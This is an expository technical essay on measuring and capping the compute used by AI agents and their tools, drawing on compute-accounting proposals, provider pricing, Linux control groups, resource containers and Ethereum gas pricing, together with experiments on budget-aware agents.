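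An example shows how much the four approaches differ. Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion active parameters took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. It generates a trillion tokens of private, reusable data, which takes 2 × 10²³ FLOPs. A smaller student model then trains on that data, using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

| Approach | What the student's count includes from the teacher | Student's total |
|---|---|---|
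| Erben and colleagues | nothing | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| European Commission | writing the data | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Casper and colleagues | writing the data and, unless the teacher is free and open, its training | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | writing the data and the teacher's training | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |

The student is well under the European threshold on the first two counts and more than five times over it on the others. If the teacher were an open model from another developer, Casper and colleagues' total would drop to 5.2 × 10²⁴, while Aguirre's would stay the same. If the teacher had ten students, Aguirre's method would add the teacher's training compute to all ten totals. That would be double counting in an estimate of the world's total computing, but it makes more sense for a cap on individual models, where the aim is to measure all the computation that contributed to each one.

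If developers train several models and people discard all but one, Aguirre's count excludes the discarded models. That exclusion seems hard to defend for agents. By the same reasoning, if a user had an agent write 100 solutions and picked the best by eye, only that one would be charged to the task, whereas the Commission counts all 100 samples in its comparable case.

Aguirre also applies the accounting to single outputs, which brings it closest to a per-task budget. His measure, Output Compute, includes the training of every model involved. If Claude's training took 10²⁵ FLOPs, the security audit's own 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs would be less than a billionth of the total, and a budget in this unit would be nearly the same for a short task as for a long one. His proposed cap on running a system therefore uses a rate, the growth in Output Compute from one output to the next divided by the time between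 them. When the same models produce both outputs, their training is in both totals and cancels out. But when an agent calls a second model for the first time, the definition, read literally, adds that model's entire training to a single step. Aguirre explains the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, which would include the call but not the training.

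## Does any single unit cover outside work?

Once somebody has decided whose work to charge to a task, they still need a unit to measure it in. The usual candidates are tokens, FLOPs, tool calls, elapsed time, energy and dollars. Four cases show where each goes wrong:

- An agent writes 200 tokens of code, and the program keeps one processor core busy for eight hours.
- An agent running on a cheap model sends a 500-token question to a much stronger one, which writes 10,000 tokens, mostly reasoning, and returns 300 of them.
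- A script starts 100 copies of the agent at once. Each copy processes 10,000 tokens and finishes in five minutes.
- An agent looks up a 200-token answer that an earlier task spent 100,000 tokens working out. The lookup is free.

### Tokens, FLOPs and tool calls

A token budget leaves out the eight-hour program's work, because an ordinary program doesn't process tokens. The stronger model does, and its tokens can be added to the agent's own, but the total treats all tokens alike. In Anthropic's *Pricing*, 10,000 output tokens cost half a cent from Claude Haiku 5.5 and 40 cents from Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, shows a hundredfold difference in price per token between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra. Prices include profit, so these aren't ratios of computation, but they suggest that 10,000 tokens can require very different amounts of computation.

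Even the amount of text in a token varies. Recent Claude models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens than older ones, so a limit of 100,000 tokens on a newer model allows only as much text as about 77,000 tokens did on an older one. Token counts do work well for the hundred copies, since the copies' counts add up to a million.

FLOPs can in principle measure the work of both programs and models, but they miss most of the work in sorting a list, compiling software or factoring a whole number, which mostly uses integer operations. Counting every processor instruction would include this work, although instructions differ a lot in how much they do. For models, a FLOP count accounts for size and can be added up across parallel copies. Customers can usually only estimate it, because most companies that sell access to their models don't publish active parameter counts.

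Tool calls are the easiest unit to count but the poorest measure of computation. The eight-hour program, the question to the stronger model and the free lookup are one call each. The hundred copies may also be a single call, if the count includes the script but not what the script starts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, had a mild version of this problem with agents that search the web. One call to their search tool can carry several queries, so they counted each query separately. That corrects the number of searches but doesn't account for their size, and one page that the agent opens can still be 50 times as long as another. A call limit caps outside work only if something else, such as a time limit on each program, caps the work in each call.

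### Time and energy

A limit on elapsed time catches the eight-hour program but misses the hundred copies, because they all run during the same five minutes. Adding up the copies' running times gives 500 minutes, which is a better measure, but a GPU can do far more work in a minute than a CPU core can.

Time is also a poor measure of a call to another model. The same request takes longer when the provider's servers are busy. Anthropic sells a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, so a user who pays more can get up to 2.5 times as much text from the same model within the same time limit.

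Energy comes closest to covering everything. All computation uses electricity, whether it involves integers, model weights or moving data in and out of memory, and the consumption of parallel machines can be summed. But energy is hard to measure for a single task. A GPU that runs a language model usually serves many customers at once, so its operator needs a rule for dividing the chip's consumption among them. Someone must also decide who pays for the power a machine draws while idle. And an energy limit doesn't fix the amount of computation, since newer chips do more operations with the same electricity.

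All of these units give a very small number for the stored answer: 200 tokens, one call, a fraction of a second. A better unit can't change this, because the work happened before the task began.

### Adding unlike things in dollars

Money makes it possible to add tokens to searches and machine time. Liu and colleagues define the cost of answering one question as

total cost = token cost + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + c_K P_K,

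where cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The token cost uses the model seller's separate prices for new input, output and text that the seller has stored from an earlier request. Liu and colleagues set a flat price of 0.1 cents for each search and each page opened. If an agent makes 14 searches, opens one page and uses 8 cents' worth of tokens, the total is 9.5 cents.

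The formula measures spending after a run, but during the run Liu and colleagues limited the number of calls. They argue that calls determine how much an agent can look up, that other researchers already use such limits, and that nobody can reliably predict how many tokens a long task will need. They tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, the web research benchmark, applying the limit separately to searches and opened pages.

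| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Searches used | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| Plain | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| Plain | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| Shown its budget | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Multiplying the limit by ten raised accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, mainly because the agent didn't use the extra calls. With a limit of 100, it made 14 searches on average and stopped when it had an answer it judged good enough or was stuck. Even this small gain is uncertain, because only 9.2% of runs had reached the limit of 30, and a higher limit could directly help only those. To explain the rise from 10.5% at a limit of 30 to 12.6% at 100, nearly a quarter of those runs would have to change from wrong to right, which is almost twice the agent's overall accuracy.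 Some of the rise is probably chance, since accuracy at the limit of 100 varied by about 1.2 points over three repeat runs.

The agent in the last row received a short guide to searching with a large or small budget, and after each tool result the software displayed how many searches and pages it had left. With 10 calls per tool, it did about as well as the plain agent with 100, for about two thirds of the cost. At a limit of 100, the guide and the counts raised accuracy to 14.6%.

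A more elaborate agent by Liu and colleagues, called BATS, checks its own answers and starts new attempts until its calls run out. With the same limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly. It used 87 searches and 14 pages per question and cost about $1.10, 11 times as much as the plain agent. The limit capped the number of calls but was a poor guide to either agent's cost or accuracy.

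Call limits matter more when a task needs many steps. On 500 software problems from SWE-bench, raising the limit from 50 to 70 calls increased a plain agent's success rate from 36.8% to 63.0%. The average number of calls rose only from 46 to 54, so many runs had evidently been cut off just before they finished.

### Whose prices?

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, tools account for about 16% of the plain agent's cost. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that search fees make up more than 90% of the maximum cost of a question in its set-up. Both add up costs in the same way, but they use very different prices.

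Li and colleagues assume that each search costs half a cent, that the agent uses its full allowance, and that the model reads ten times as many tokens as it writes. They use the prices of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The smallest allowance includes five searches, which cost 2.5 cents. GPT-OSS-20B reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for less than a tenth of a cent, so searches account for about 97% of the total. The agents in the experiments searched a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so nobody paid these search fees.

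At Claude Opus 5.5's list price, the same numbers of tokens would cost 12 cents, and searches' share of the cost would fall to 17%. A higher search price would raise that share instead. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge one cent per web search, ten times what Liu and colleagues assumed. At that price, searches would make up over 60% of the plain agent's cost at the limit of 100. A dollar budget therefore needs a fixed price list, because which activity it restricts most depends on the prices.

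### An enforced dollar cap

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap on sessions in Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the loop between the model and its tools. A session is one run of an agent, including any subagents. Anthropic's servers add up the session's tokens at each model's list price, its web searches at $10 per 1,000 and its running time at $0.08 per hour, and they check the total before each model request. Once the total reaches the cap, they send no more requests, and the session pauses with its files intact until the customer raises or removes the cap.

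All of the session's threads, which are agents working side by side, share one cap, and calls to an advisor model count at that model's own price. The cap therefore accounts correctly for both the stronger model and the hundred copies, as long as they run inside the session.

| Item | Amount | List price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent, Opus 5.5 | 200,000 tokens read, 40,000 written | $4 and $20 per million | $1.60 |
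| Four subagents, Sonnet 5.5 | 600,000 tokens read, 80,000 written | $2 and $10 per million | $2.00 |
| Web searches | 60 | $0.01 each | $0.60 |
| Web pages fetched | 100 | none | $0.00 |
| Running time | 1.5 hours | $0.08 per hour | $0.12 |
| Total | | | $4.32 |

Running time costs $0.12 even if all five agents work for the full 90 minutes, because Anthropic counts overlapping time only once. Fetching the 100 pages has no separate charge, but the text counts as input when a model reads it.

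Suppose the main agent also calls a tool supplied by the customer. The tool starts a job on eight of the customer's own GPUs and immediately replies that the job has begun. The new text in the call and reply adds about half a cent to the session's recorded total. The job runs for 24 hours, or 192 GPU-hours. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, roughly the rate for the RSA-260 computation, that is worth about $670, more than 150 times the recorded total. If the models had 100 billion active parameters each and the GPUs ran at a fifth of their peak speed, the job would do about 750 times as much arithmetic as all five agents together.

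The job isn't among the priced items, so the recorded total stays below the cap. Reaching the cap wouldn't stop the job either, because a paused session makes no new model requests but still accepts results from tools that were already running.

Anthropic treats missing prices in two opposite ways. A customer can't create a session with a budget if any of its models has no public list price, because the servers couldn't calculate the cost of using that model. A web fetch has no price either, but the servers count it as zero. Refusing unpriced work keeps a budget complete but makes some useful tools unavailable. Counting unpriced work as zero is harmless for a web fetch but would leave a serious gap in the budget if the work used a GPU cluster.

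Spending can also exceed the cap, because the servers check the total only between requests. In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) set a ten-cent cap for an agent writing a market report. The agent ran one script and ten searches, and the session paused at 12 cents. Avilla describes the cap as counting the cost of tokens, but ten searches at a cent each would alone account for 10 of the 12 cents, which fits the wider list of counted costs in *Session budgets*. After Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent finished the report for $1.83.

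An overshoot of two cents hardly matters, but a single request can cost much more. Reading 900,000 new tokens alone costs $3.60 with Opus 5.5, and each thread may have one request in progress when the total reaches the cap. Anyone who needs a firm $5 limit would have to set the cap lower and restrict the size of requests. The cap also applies to each run separately, so an agent scheduled to start every hour could spend $5 each time, or $120 a day.

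### What an hour of code costs

Outside Managed Agents, Anthropic prices its code-execution containers separately. Every organisation gets 1,550 free hours a month, enough to keep two containers running continuously, and then pays $0.05 per container-hour, with a five-minute minimum each time. Anthropic also waives the charge whenever the request includes the current version of its web search or web fetch tool. The same program can therefore cost nothing or $0.05 an hour, depending on what else is in the request.

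This gap is small in terms of computation. With one processor per container, 1,550 hours of running code uses at most 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs at the rate assumed earlier for one core. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses the same amount to process 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $28 as output at Opus 5.5's price. The computation in a month of free code execution is therefore comparable to that in a few long agent sessions.

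AWS, Amazon's cloud company, measures usage more finely. According to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, the code interpreter costs $0.0895 for each hour of processor time a program actually uses and $0.00945 per hour for each gigabyte of memory, billed by the second. A program that computes for an hour with 4 GB of memory costs about 13 cents. If it spends that hour waiting for another server, it costs about 4 cents, all for memory. Anthropic's hourly price would be the same in both cases. The AWS method is better for a budget that is supposed to reflect computing, because it distinguishes work from waiting.

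The same AWS price list also includes Web Answer, which searches the web and writes an answer with sources for one cent per call, regardless of the answer's length. The price therefore doesn't reflect the size of a call, and a dollar limit on the service works like a limit on the number of calls.

Even an accurate bill doesn't measure computation, because the amount a dollar buys varies widely. On an Anthropic container at $0.05 an hour, a dollar buys up to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. At Opus 5.5's output price, it would buy 10¹⁶ FLOPs from a model with 100 billion active parameters. On a rented GPU at $3.50 an hour, running at a fifth of its peak speed, it buys about 2 × 10¹⁷, nearly 60 times as much as on the container. Anthropic also sells the same tokens at half price to customers who can wait and at double price in fast mode. A dollar cap still works for a company that wants to control its bill,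 but it only loosely limits what an agent can compute, and the limit gets looser as computing gets cheaper.

### Several limits instead of one

An operator can avoid choosing a unit by setting separate limits, for example on tokens, searches, processor time and money. Each limit then covers work that another misses. A limit on processor time stops the eight-hour program without anyone having to set a price for it, and a token limit that all copies share stops the hundred copies. (How to share a limit among helpers is a problem of its own.)

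An agent with several limits needs a way to judge how much of its budget is left. Li and colleagues use the scarcer resource:

remaining share = min(searches left / searches allowed, tokens left / tokens allowed).

An agent with 4 of 10 searches and 3,000 of 4,000 tokens left has a remaining share of 0.4, the smaller of the two fractions. The method keeps several unfinished lines of research, and the model rates how promising each one is from 0.1 to 1. The method then raises each rating to the power of 1 divided by the remaining share and chooses which line to continue with probabilities proportional to the results. At the start, a line rated 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one rated 0.4. When the remaining share is 0.4, it is 5.7 times as likely, so the agent concentrates on its highest-rated line as resources run out.

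With GPT-OSS-20B, this method got 33.8% of answers exactly right with at most five searches per question. A majority vote over independent attempts reached 33.4% with 20 searches. The accounting is simple, though: it counts only the tokens the model writes, treats each successful search as one unit and ignores failed searches. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real tools differ widely in price and speed, and leave that problem for later work.

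Separate limits also waste resources, because an agent can't exchange one allowance for another. BATS stops when either of its allowances runs out, and on average it used 87 of its 100 searches but only 14 of its 100 pages. For customer-service tasks, Liu and colleagues switched to a single limit on all calls, so that the agent could divide them as it liked. That works when the calls are of similar size, but a single limit on searches and GPU jobs would again require a way to compare them.

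When each resource has its own limit, the combined maximum can be much higher than the operator intended. Suppose some tasks need $5 worth of tokens and few searches, while others need $5 worth of searches and few tokens. An operator who wants both kinds to finish has to allow $5 for each resource, so a task that uses both allowances fully costs $10. Adding an overall cap of $5 fixes this for everything that has a price. Liu and colleagues say that controlling agents under several limits at once is an open problem, partly because models tend to underestimate what they use. Any resource the operator forgets to list has no limit.

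### The wrong unit or no meter

The session budget did not count the GPU job because Anthropic's servers received no data on how long it ran. Dollars are a good unit for the job, as are GPU-hours, energy and, for dense arithmetic, FLOPs, but switching the budget from dollars to energy would not have supplied the missing measurement. The customer would have to measure the job, for example by having the tool report its GPU-hours, and charge for them at a fixed internal price. Alternatively, the customer could deny the agent access to the GPUs, which requires no measurement.

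A token budget misses the eight-hour program for the opposite reason. If the program runs on AWS, its work is fully observed, because AWS measures processor time by the second for billing. A token count doesn't include that time, so changing the unit solves the problem here.

How much a buyer can learn about work done on other companies' servers often depends on how the seller charges. When the seller charges by use, the bill includes the seller's own measurement, so the buyer doesn't need access to the machines. With a flat price, the buyer learns only that a call took place. A free service, such as the registry that `npm audit` contacts, may leave no record beyond the agent's own request.

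Dollars currently cover more outside work than any other unit, because companies already measure what they sell. Energy would cover the most if every machine had a meter and every operator shared the readings. The table assumes that someone observes the work, and its last column lists what that observer would need.

| Unit | Eight-hour program | Stronger model | Hundred copies | Free stored answer | What somebody has to observe |
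|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | No, it processes none | Partly, ignores the model's size | Yes | Only the reading | Usage records of every model |
| FLOPs | Partly, omits integer work | Yes | Yes | Only the lookup | Operation counts and model sizes |
| Tool calls | No, counts as one | No, counts as one | Only if each copy counts | Counts as one | Every call, including those made by scripts |
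| Elapsed time | Yes, on a known machine | Partly, depends on speed | No, the copies overlap | Only the lookup | Start and finish |
| Energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the lookup | Power use of every machine, divided among its users |
| Dollars | Only if the machine has a price | Yes, unless the price is flat | Yes | Nothing beyond the reading | Bills or metered use, and a fixed price list |

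## How do operating systems and blockchains charge for work that is handed on?

A program on a shared computer can start other programs, much as an agent can start subagents. Operating systems limit these programs in two ways. The older way has the same fault as giving every copy of an agent a fresh token budget.

### Limits on a process and limits on a group

A process is a running program. On Unix-like systems such as Linux, a user can limit a process's processor time, the number of seconds it spends computing. The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides when each process runs, so it can measure this time and kill a process that reaches its limit.

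A process creates another by copying itself, which is called forking. According to the Linux manual, the copy inherits the time limit (*getrlimit(2)*), but its time counter starts at zero (*fork(2)*), so every child gets the full allowance. With a limit of 60 seconds, a program that starts 99 children can use 6,000 seconds. Another setting caps the number of processes a user may have at once, but not their total time. If each process starts a successor just before its own time runs out, the program can run forever with no more than two processes at once.

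Control groups, a newer feature of Linux, apply the limit to a set of processes. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that every process belongs to exactly one group and that a new process starts in its creator's group. Groups can contain smaller groups, and a limit on the outer group applies to everything inside it. The table compares the most processor time a program can get under each method.

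| What the program does | 60 seconds per process | 60 seconds for the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alone | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Starts 9 children | 600 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Starts 99 children | 6,000 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Starts a successor each time | no maximum | 60 seconds |

The last column takes extra work because the kernel's own processor limit for a group limits the rate of use, not the total. An administrator can allow a group 0.1 seconds of processor time in every 0.1 seconds of clock time, which amounts to one core. A hundred processes would have to share that core, but they could still use 28,800 seconds of processor time in eight hours. To enforce a total, a supervising program has to read the group's time counter, which includes all its descendants, and kill the group when the counter reaches 60 seconds. The kill command also catches processes that are forking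 at that moment. If the supervisor checks once a second, a group with one core overshoots by about a second at most.

The members of a group can share its limit without dividing it in advance. A group limited to one core can contain ten smaller groups that may each use up to one core, but together they still get only one. Sun (2026), in *[PATCH] Docs/admin-guide/cgroup-v2*, points out that nested processor limits can slow a program more than the tightest of them would alone, because the kernel enforces each level separately.

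An ordinary user's program can create groups inside its own group, but it can't move a process out of that group. It can still send a request to a database server that was already running. The server does the work in its own group, so the operating system charges almost nothing to the group that sent the request.

### Charging a server's work to the client

Banga, Druschel and Mogul proposed a solution to this problem for web servers in *Resource containers* (1999). A single web server process may handle thousands of connections, so an operating system that charges processes can't tell one client's work from another's. The kernel also does much of the network processing itself, and most systems at the time charged that work to whichever process happened to be running when the data arrived, or to no process at all.

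A resource container is an account for one activity, such as answering one client's request. The server opens a container when a client connects. Before working on the client's request, the server links its current thread (the sequence of instructions the processor is running) to the container, and the kernel charges the thread's time to it. When the server switches to another client, it links the thread to that client's container instead. The kernel also charges each container for processing its connection's network traffic. If a request needs a separate program, the server passes the container to that program, and the kernel charges the program's work to the same container.

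Containers can be nested, as control groups can, and a parent's limit covers all its children. The main experiment used this to protect a web server from the programs it started. The server ran on a 500 MHz workstation and delivered a small page from memory, while other requests started separate programs that each needed about two seconds of processor time. With four of these programs running, the server got only 40% of the processor and delivered pages at 44% of its maximum rate.

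Banga and colleagues first tried a system that charged network processing to the right process but had no containers. This more accurate charging made the page rate fall further, because the server had been benefiting from work that the kernel had failed to charge to it. They then put all the separate programs' containers inside one parent container, limited to 30% of the processor in one test and 10% in another. The kernel enforced both limits almost exactly, and the page rate stayed nearly constant as the number of programs rose from one to five.

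The accounting took so little time that opening a new container for every request left the server's throughput effectively unchanged. Containers also helped against a flood of fake connection requests, because the server could assign the attackers' traffic to a container with the lowest priority. The server then kept about 73% of its normal throughput at 70,000 fake requests a second, whereas without containers 10,000 a second brought it almost to a halt.

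The scheme relies on the server to link each piece of work to the right container. The kernel measures the time but cannot check which client the work was for. A badly written server could charge one client for another's request, and the total would still be correct.

### A group for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues measured the tool use of programming agents and then built AgentCgroup, a controller that applies control groups to individual tool calls. The tools use memory in short bursts, so a single limit for the whole container either leaves most of the memory idle or kills ordinary test runs.

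AgentCgroup gives each agent a group and each shell command a smaller group inside it. A wrapper around the shell creates the smaller group, puts the command into it, records its peak memory and running time, and deletes the group when the command ends. The agent itself needs no changes. Since Linux can't delete a group that still contains a running process, a job the command leaves in the background should remain under the agent's overall limit.

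The agent can also attach a hint to a command, for example that a test suite will need a lot of memory, and the wrapper sets the command's limit accordingly. When memory runs short, AgentCgroup slows low-priority commands down and then freezes them, so that the agent doesn't lose its work. If Linux still has to kill a command, the wrapper adds a message to the error output with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. A language model can read this message and run fewer tests at a time, whereas an ordinary program could do little with it.

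Zheng and colleagues tested the prototype by replaying the memory use of three recorded sessions at 50 times the original speed. Together, the sessions needed about 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, Linux killed one of them. AgentCgroup slowed the low-priority sessions down, so all three finished and the high-priority session took only 2.8% longer. The test involved no live agents, so it can't show whether agents give accurate hints or make good use of the messages.

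The prototype manages competition for memory and processor time but doesn't set a total for each task. The data for a total are already available, because the kernel's time counter for the agent's group includes every command in that group.

### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers, called nodes, keep in agreement. It also stores programs, called contracts. When somebody sends a transaction that runs a contract, every node runs the contract to check the result. A contract with an endless loop could therefore occupy the whole network, and the nodes can't detect every such loop in advance.

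Ethereum charges for each instruction in a unit called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a maximum amount of gas and pays for what the transaction uses. Before running each instruction, a node subtracts that instruction's price from the remaining gas. If too little is left, the node stops and undoes the contract's changes, but the sender still pays because the nodes have already done the work. The charge depends on which instructions run, not on the program's length. The one-line loop from earlier that tests ten million numbers would use about ten million times the gas of a single test.

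On Ethereum, a contract that calls another gives it part of its remaining gas. The second contract can pass part of that on to a third, and any unused gas returns to the caller. Calls can't create gas, because whatever a contract hands on is subtracted from its own supply. In the earlier example, where agents each start five copies, two levels deep, a fresh budget for every copy allowed 31 times the original amount. Under Ethereum's rule, the whole tree would share the original amount.

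Before October 2016, a caller could hand on all its gas, as RareSkills' *EIP-150 and the 63/64 Rule for Gas* explains. Since then, a caller with N units left, after paying for the call itself, can pass on at most

N − ⌊N/64⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A contract with 640,000 units can hand on 630,000 and keeps 10,000. If the second contract also hands on as much as it can, the third gets 620,157. Should the third run out, the second still has 9,843 units with which to record the failure or return an error.

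The rule also limits how deeply calls can nest. Even if calls used no gas, only about half the original gas could reach the 44th level. Ethereum already had a fixed limit of 1,024 levels, but attackers could exploit it by nesting calls almost that deep and then calling someone else's contract, whose own calls would fail. With the new rule and the gas charges at the time, gas ran out after about 340 levels, so attackers could no longer reach the fixed limit.

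### The attacks of 2016

Gas protects nodes only if its prices match the work they do. On 22 September 2016, an attacker began filling Ethereum's blocks, the batches in which it processes transactions, with EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another contract's code. Ethereum charged only 20 units of gas for each use, but nodes had to read the information from disk (Wilcke, 2016, *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*). The attacker used the instruction about 50,000 times per block. Nodes needed up to 20–60 seconds to check such a block, and the network produced blocks at a half to a third of its usual rate (Buterin, 2016, *Transaction spam attack*).

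At 60 seconds, each lookup took about 1.2 milliseconds. A later proposal for Rootstock, another blockchain with similar instructions, assumes that one unit of gas pays for 30 nanoseconds of work. At that rate, 20 units pay for 0.6 microseconds, about 1/2,000 of the time a lookup took. The price was clearly far too low, although the exact ratio depends on the hardware and the nodes' software, which developers soon improved. The attack cost only hundreds of dollars a day, according to Week in Ethereum News' *DevCon2 News*.

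As a temporary defence, Swende (2016) asked the operators who assemble blocks to lower the gas limit per block to 500,000 in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*. The lower limit slowed ordinary users as well as the attacker. Buterin (2016) set out the lasting remedy, a price change known as EIP-150, in *Gas cost changes for IO-heavy operations*.

| Instruction | Old price | New price |
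|---|---|---|
| Look up the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 |
| Look up an account's balance | 20 | 400 |
| Read a stored value | 50 | 200 |
| Call another contract | 40 | 700 |
| Delete a contract | 0 | 5,000 |

The attacker's 50,000 lookups used a million units of gas at the old price and would use 35 million at the new one, more than six times the recommended new block limit of 5.5 million. At the new price, a block with that limit has room for fewer than 8,000 lookups, while a block under the emergency limit of 500,000 units had room for 25,000 at the old price. Repricing therefore restricted the attack more than the emergency limit did and left 11 times as much gas for everybody's transactions.

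Raising the price of a call from 40 to 700 gas could have broken existing contracts. Many calculated how much gas to hand on by subtracting 40 from what they had left. At the new price, they would have requested more than was available, and their calls would have failed. EIP-150 therefore also changed the rule so that a contract that requests too much receives the maximum.

Ethereum's charges needed more than one correction. About a month after EIP-150, *EIP-160* (Buterin, 2016) raised the charge for exponentiation, which benchmarks suggested was four to eight times too low. *EIP-1884* (Swende, 2019) proposed further increases because Ethereum's stored data had grown and some instructions now took more work. According to *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes*, the 2016 increases had been too small, and charges needed to rise again, about threefold. A node now charges 2,600 units the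 first time a transaction looks up an account and 100 when it looks up the same account again, because the data are then already in memory.

The right charge also depends on the machine. Category Labs' *Monad initial spec proposal* sets 10,100 units for the same first lookup on Monad, a blockchain whose software makes disk reads take relatively more resources. Ethereum's developers were still measuring running times in January 2026, when Silva's *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (2026) used benchmarks to choose instructions for another increase in charges.

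Some developers would replace the single unit with a separate kind of gas for each resource. They would then have to decide what a contract hands on when it calls another. *Gas overflow for multidimensional fee markets* describes a design in which each instruction first uses the gas for its own resource and then draws on a common reserve. A call passes on all the separate kinds of gas, and the caller decides only how much of the reserve to include. A contract that ran short of gas for one resource could then keep running as long as the reserve lasted.

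### Work done off the chain

Gas covers only instructions that the nodes run. Anyone can do a long calculation on their own computer, send the result to a contract in a transaction, and pay gas only for the contract to receive and use it. The result might be wrong, but the contract can require a short cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, which nodes can check without running the program again.

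The Ethereum Foundation lists a price of 45,000 units for the main step of checking many such proofs, plus 34,000 for each pair of values in the check. Groth16, a common type of proof, needs four pairs:

45,000 + 4 × 34,000 = 181,000 units.

The basic charge of 21,000 gas for any transaction brings the total to 202,000, before smaller charges for sending and preparing the data. The charge for the main step is the same whether the original calculation took a million steps or a trillion. Producing the proof usually takes much more computing than the original calculation, and gas doesn't cover that work either.

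For Ethereum, this omission is deliberate and useful. Gas exists to protect the nodes, and a calculation on somebody else's computer doesn't burden them. Moving work off the chain leaves them more capacity for other transactions. But gas would fail as a limit on how much computing goes into a contract's answer, just as a token budget would if it counted only the tokens in a solver's one-line reply.

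The price of an instruction on the chain can account for outside work that predictably follows from it. Some systems now prove entire Ethereum blocks, and Buterin (2024) notes in *EIP-7667* that blocks with many hash calculations take much longer to prove than average ones. Developers originally based the price of hashing on how long it takes on an ordinary processor. Buterin proposed raising the price to reflect the work of the computers that make the proofs. The nodes still wouldn't measure that work, but whoever caused it would pay more.

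### What the working schemes share

Control groups, resource containers and gas all depend on an authority that can observe every operation they charge for, and on a rule that charges a helper's work to whoever requested it. Gas adds up different kinds of work in one unit, so the amount charged for each operation must also track the resources it actually uses. Control groups can avoid this requirement by limiting processor time and memory separately.

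Meeting only some of these conditions isn't enough. Under the old process limits, the kernel measured every second, but it started a new count for each child process. In 2016, Ethereum's nodes counted every instruction and no call could create gas, but the price of one instruction was wrong by a large factor. With off-chain work, the prices and the rule for calls may both be sound, but the nodes don't observe the work, so they can't charge for it.

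Ethereum achieves complete observation by having many nodes repeat the same work, which would be far too wasteful for most computing. A kernel achieves it with little extra work, because no program can use the processor without it, but it can track only what happens on one machine. An agent may use a model on one company's servers, a sandbox on another's and a search engine on a third's, and no kernel covers all three.

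## How can an agent's budget be passed on to its tools and subagents?

Agent frameworks have nothing like a kernel that tracks all of an agent's work, and some users discovered this when they were billed. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending from 2023 to 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150. In another case, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days while the agent repeatedly compressed its own context.

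Khan selected 21 popular open-source projects on GitHub that either offered a budget setting or had a public complaint about runaway spending, then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "token limit" and "infinite loop". The table sorts the 110 entries found by cause. Of these, 47 aren't confirmed overruns. They are mostly developers' admissions that a limit was missing and users' requests for one.

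| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that users couldn't see | 22 |
| Context that kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data that kept growing | 13 |
| No budget feature | 12 |
| Work handed out to several agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The counts by cause are rough. Two readers' agreement was 0.84 when they sorted the entries by type of report but only 0.44 when they assigned causes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The catalogue also can't be used to estimate how common overruns are, because Khan looked where people had complained. Khan did find possible cases in 12 of 20 other projects chosen only for their popularity. Because most of the complaints concern bills, the catalogue probably misses outside computation that cost the user nothing.

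Developers often repaired a reported fault within a day or two. By then, at least one user had always paid for it.

### Telling the model its budget

The simplest method is to tell the model how much it may spend. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried this on 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 units and a choice of 20 tools, priced at 5 to 50 units per call. A run that went over budget counted as a failure.

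| What the agent had | GPT-4.1 mini over budget | GPT-4.1 mini solved | GPT-5 nano over budget | GPT-5 nano solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost information | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending so far | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
| Outside software that blocks calls | 0% | 44.9–63.8% | 0% | 52.8–76.0% |

The last row covers five methods. The most successful, INTENT, uses another model to simulate the rest of the agent's plan before each call. It divides each tool's price by the estimated chance that the call will work, so a tool that costs 10 units and works half the time counts as 20. If the plan looks too expensive, INTENT blocks the call and the agent has to reconsider. It also blocks any call that costs more than the agent has left. This simpler rule guarantees that the agent stays within its budget, while the simulation helps it spend that budget well.

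In Wu, Lee and colleagues' *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models answered 500 questions with a nominal budget of $10,000 for web searches. Before each question, the prompt gave the price of a search and the number of searches the model could still afford. Most models went over budget anyway, and two often did so even at prices above $50, which allowed fewer than 200 searches. When the prompt gave the budget, the price and the number of searches so far, but left the model to work out the remainder, every model failed to control its use of search.

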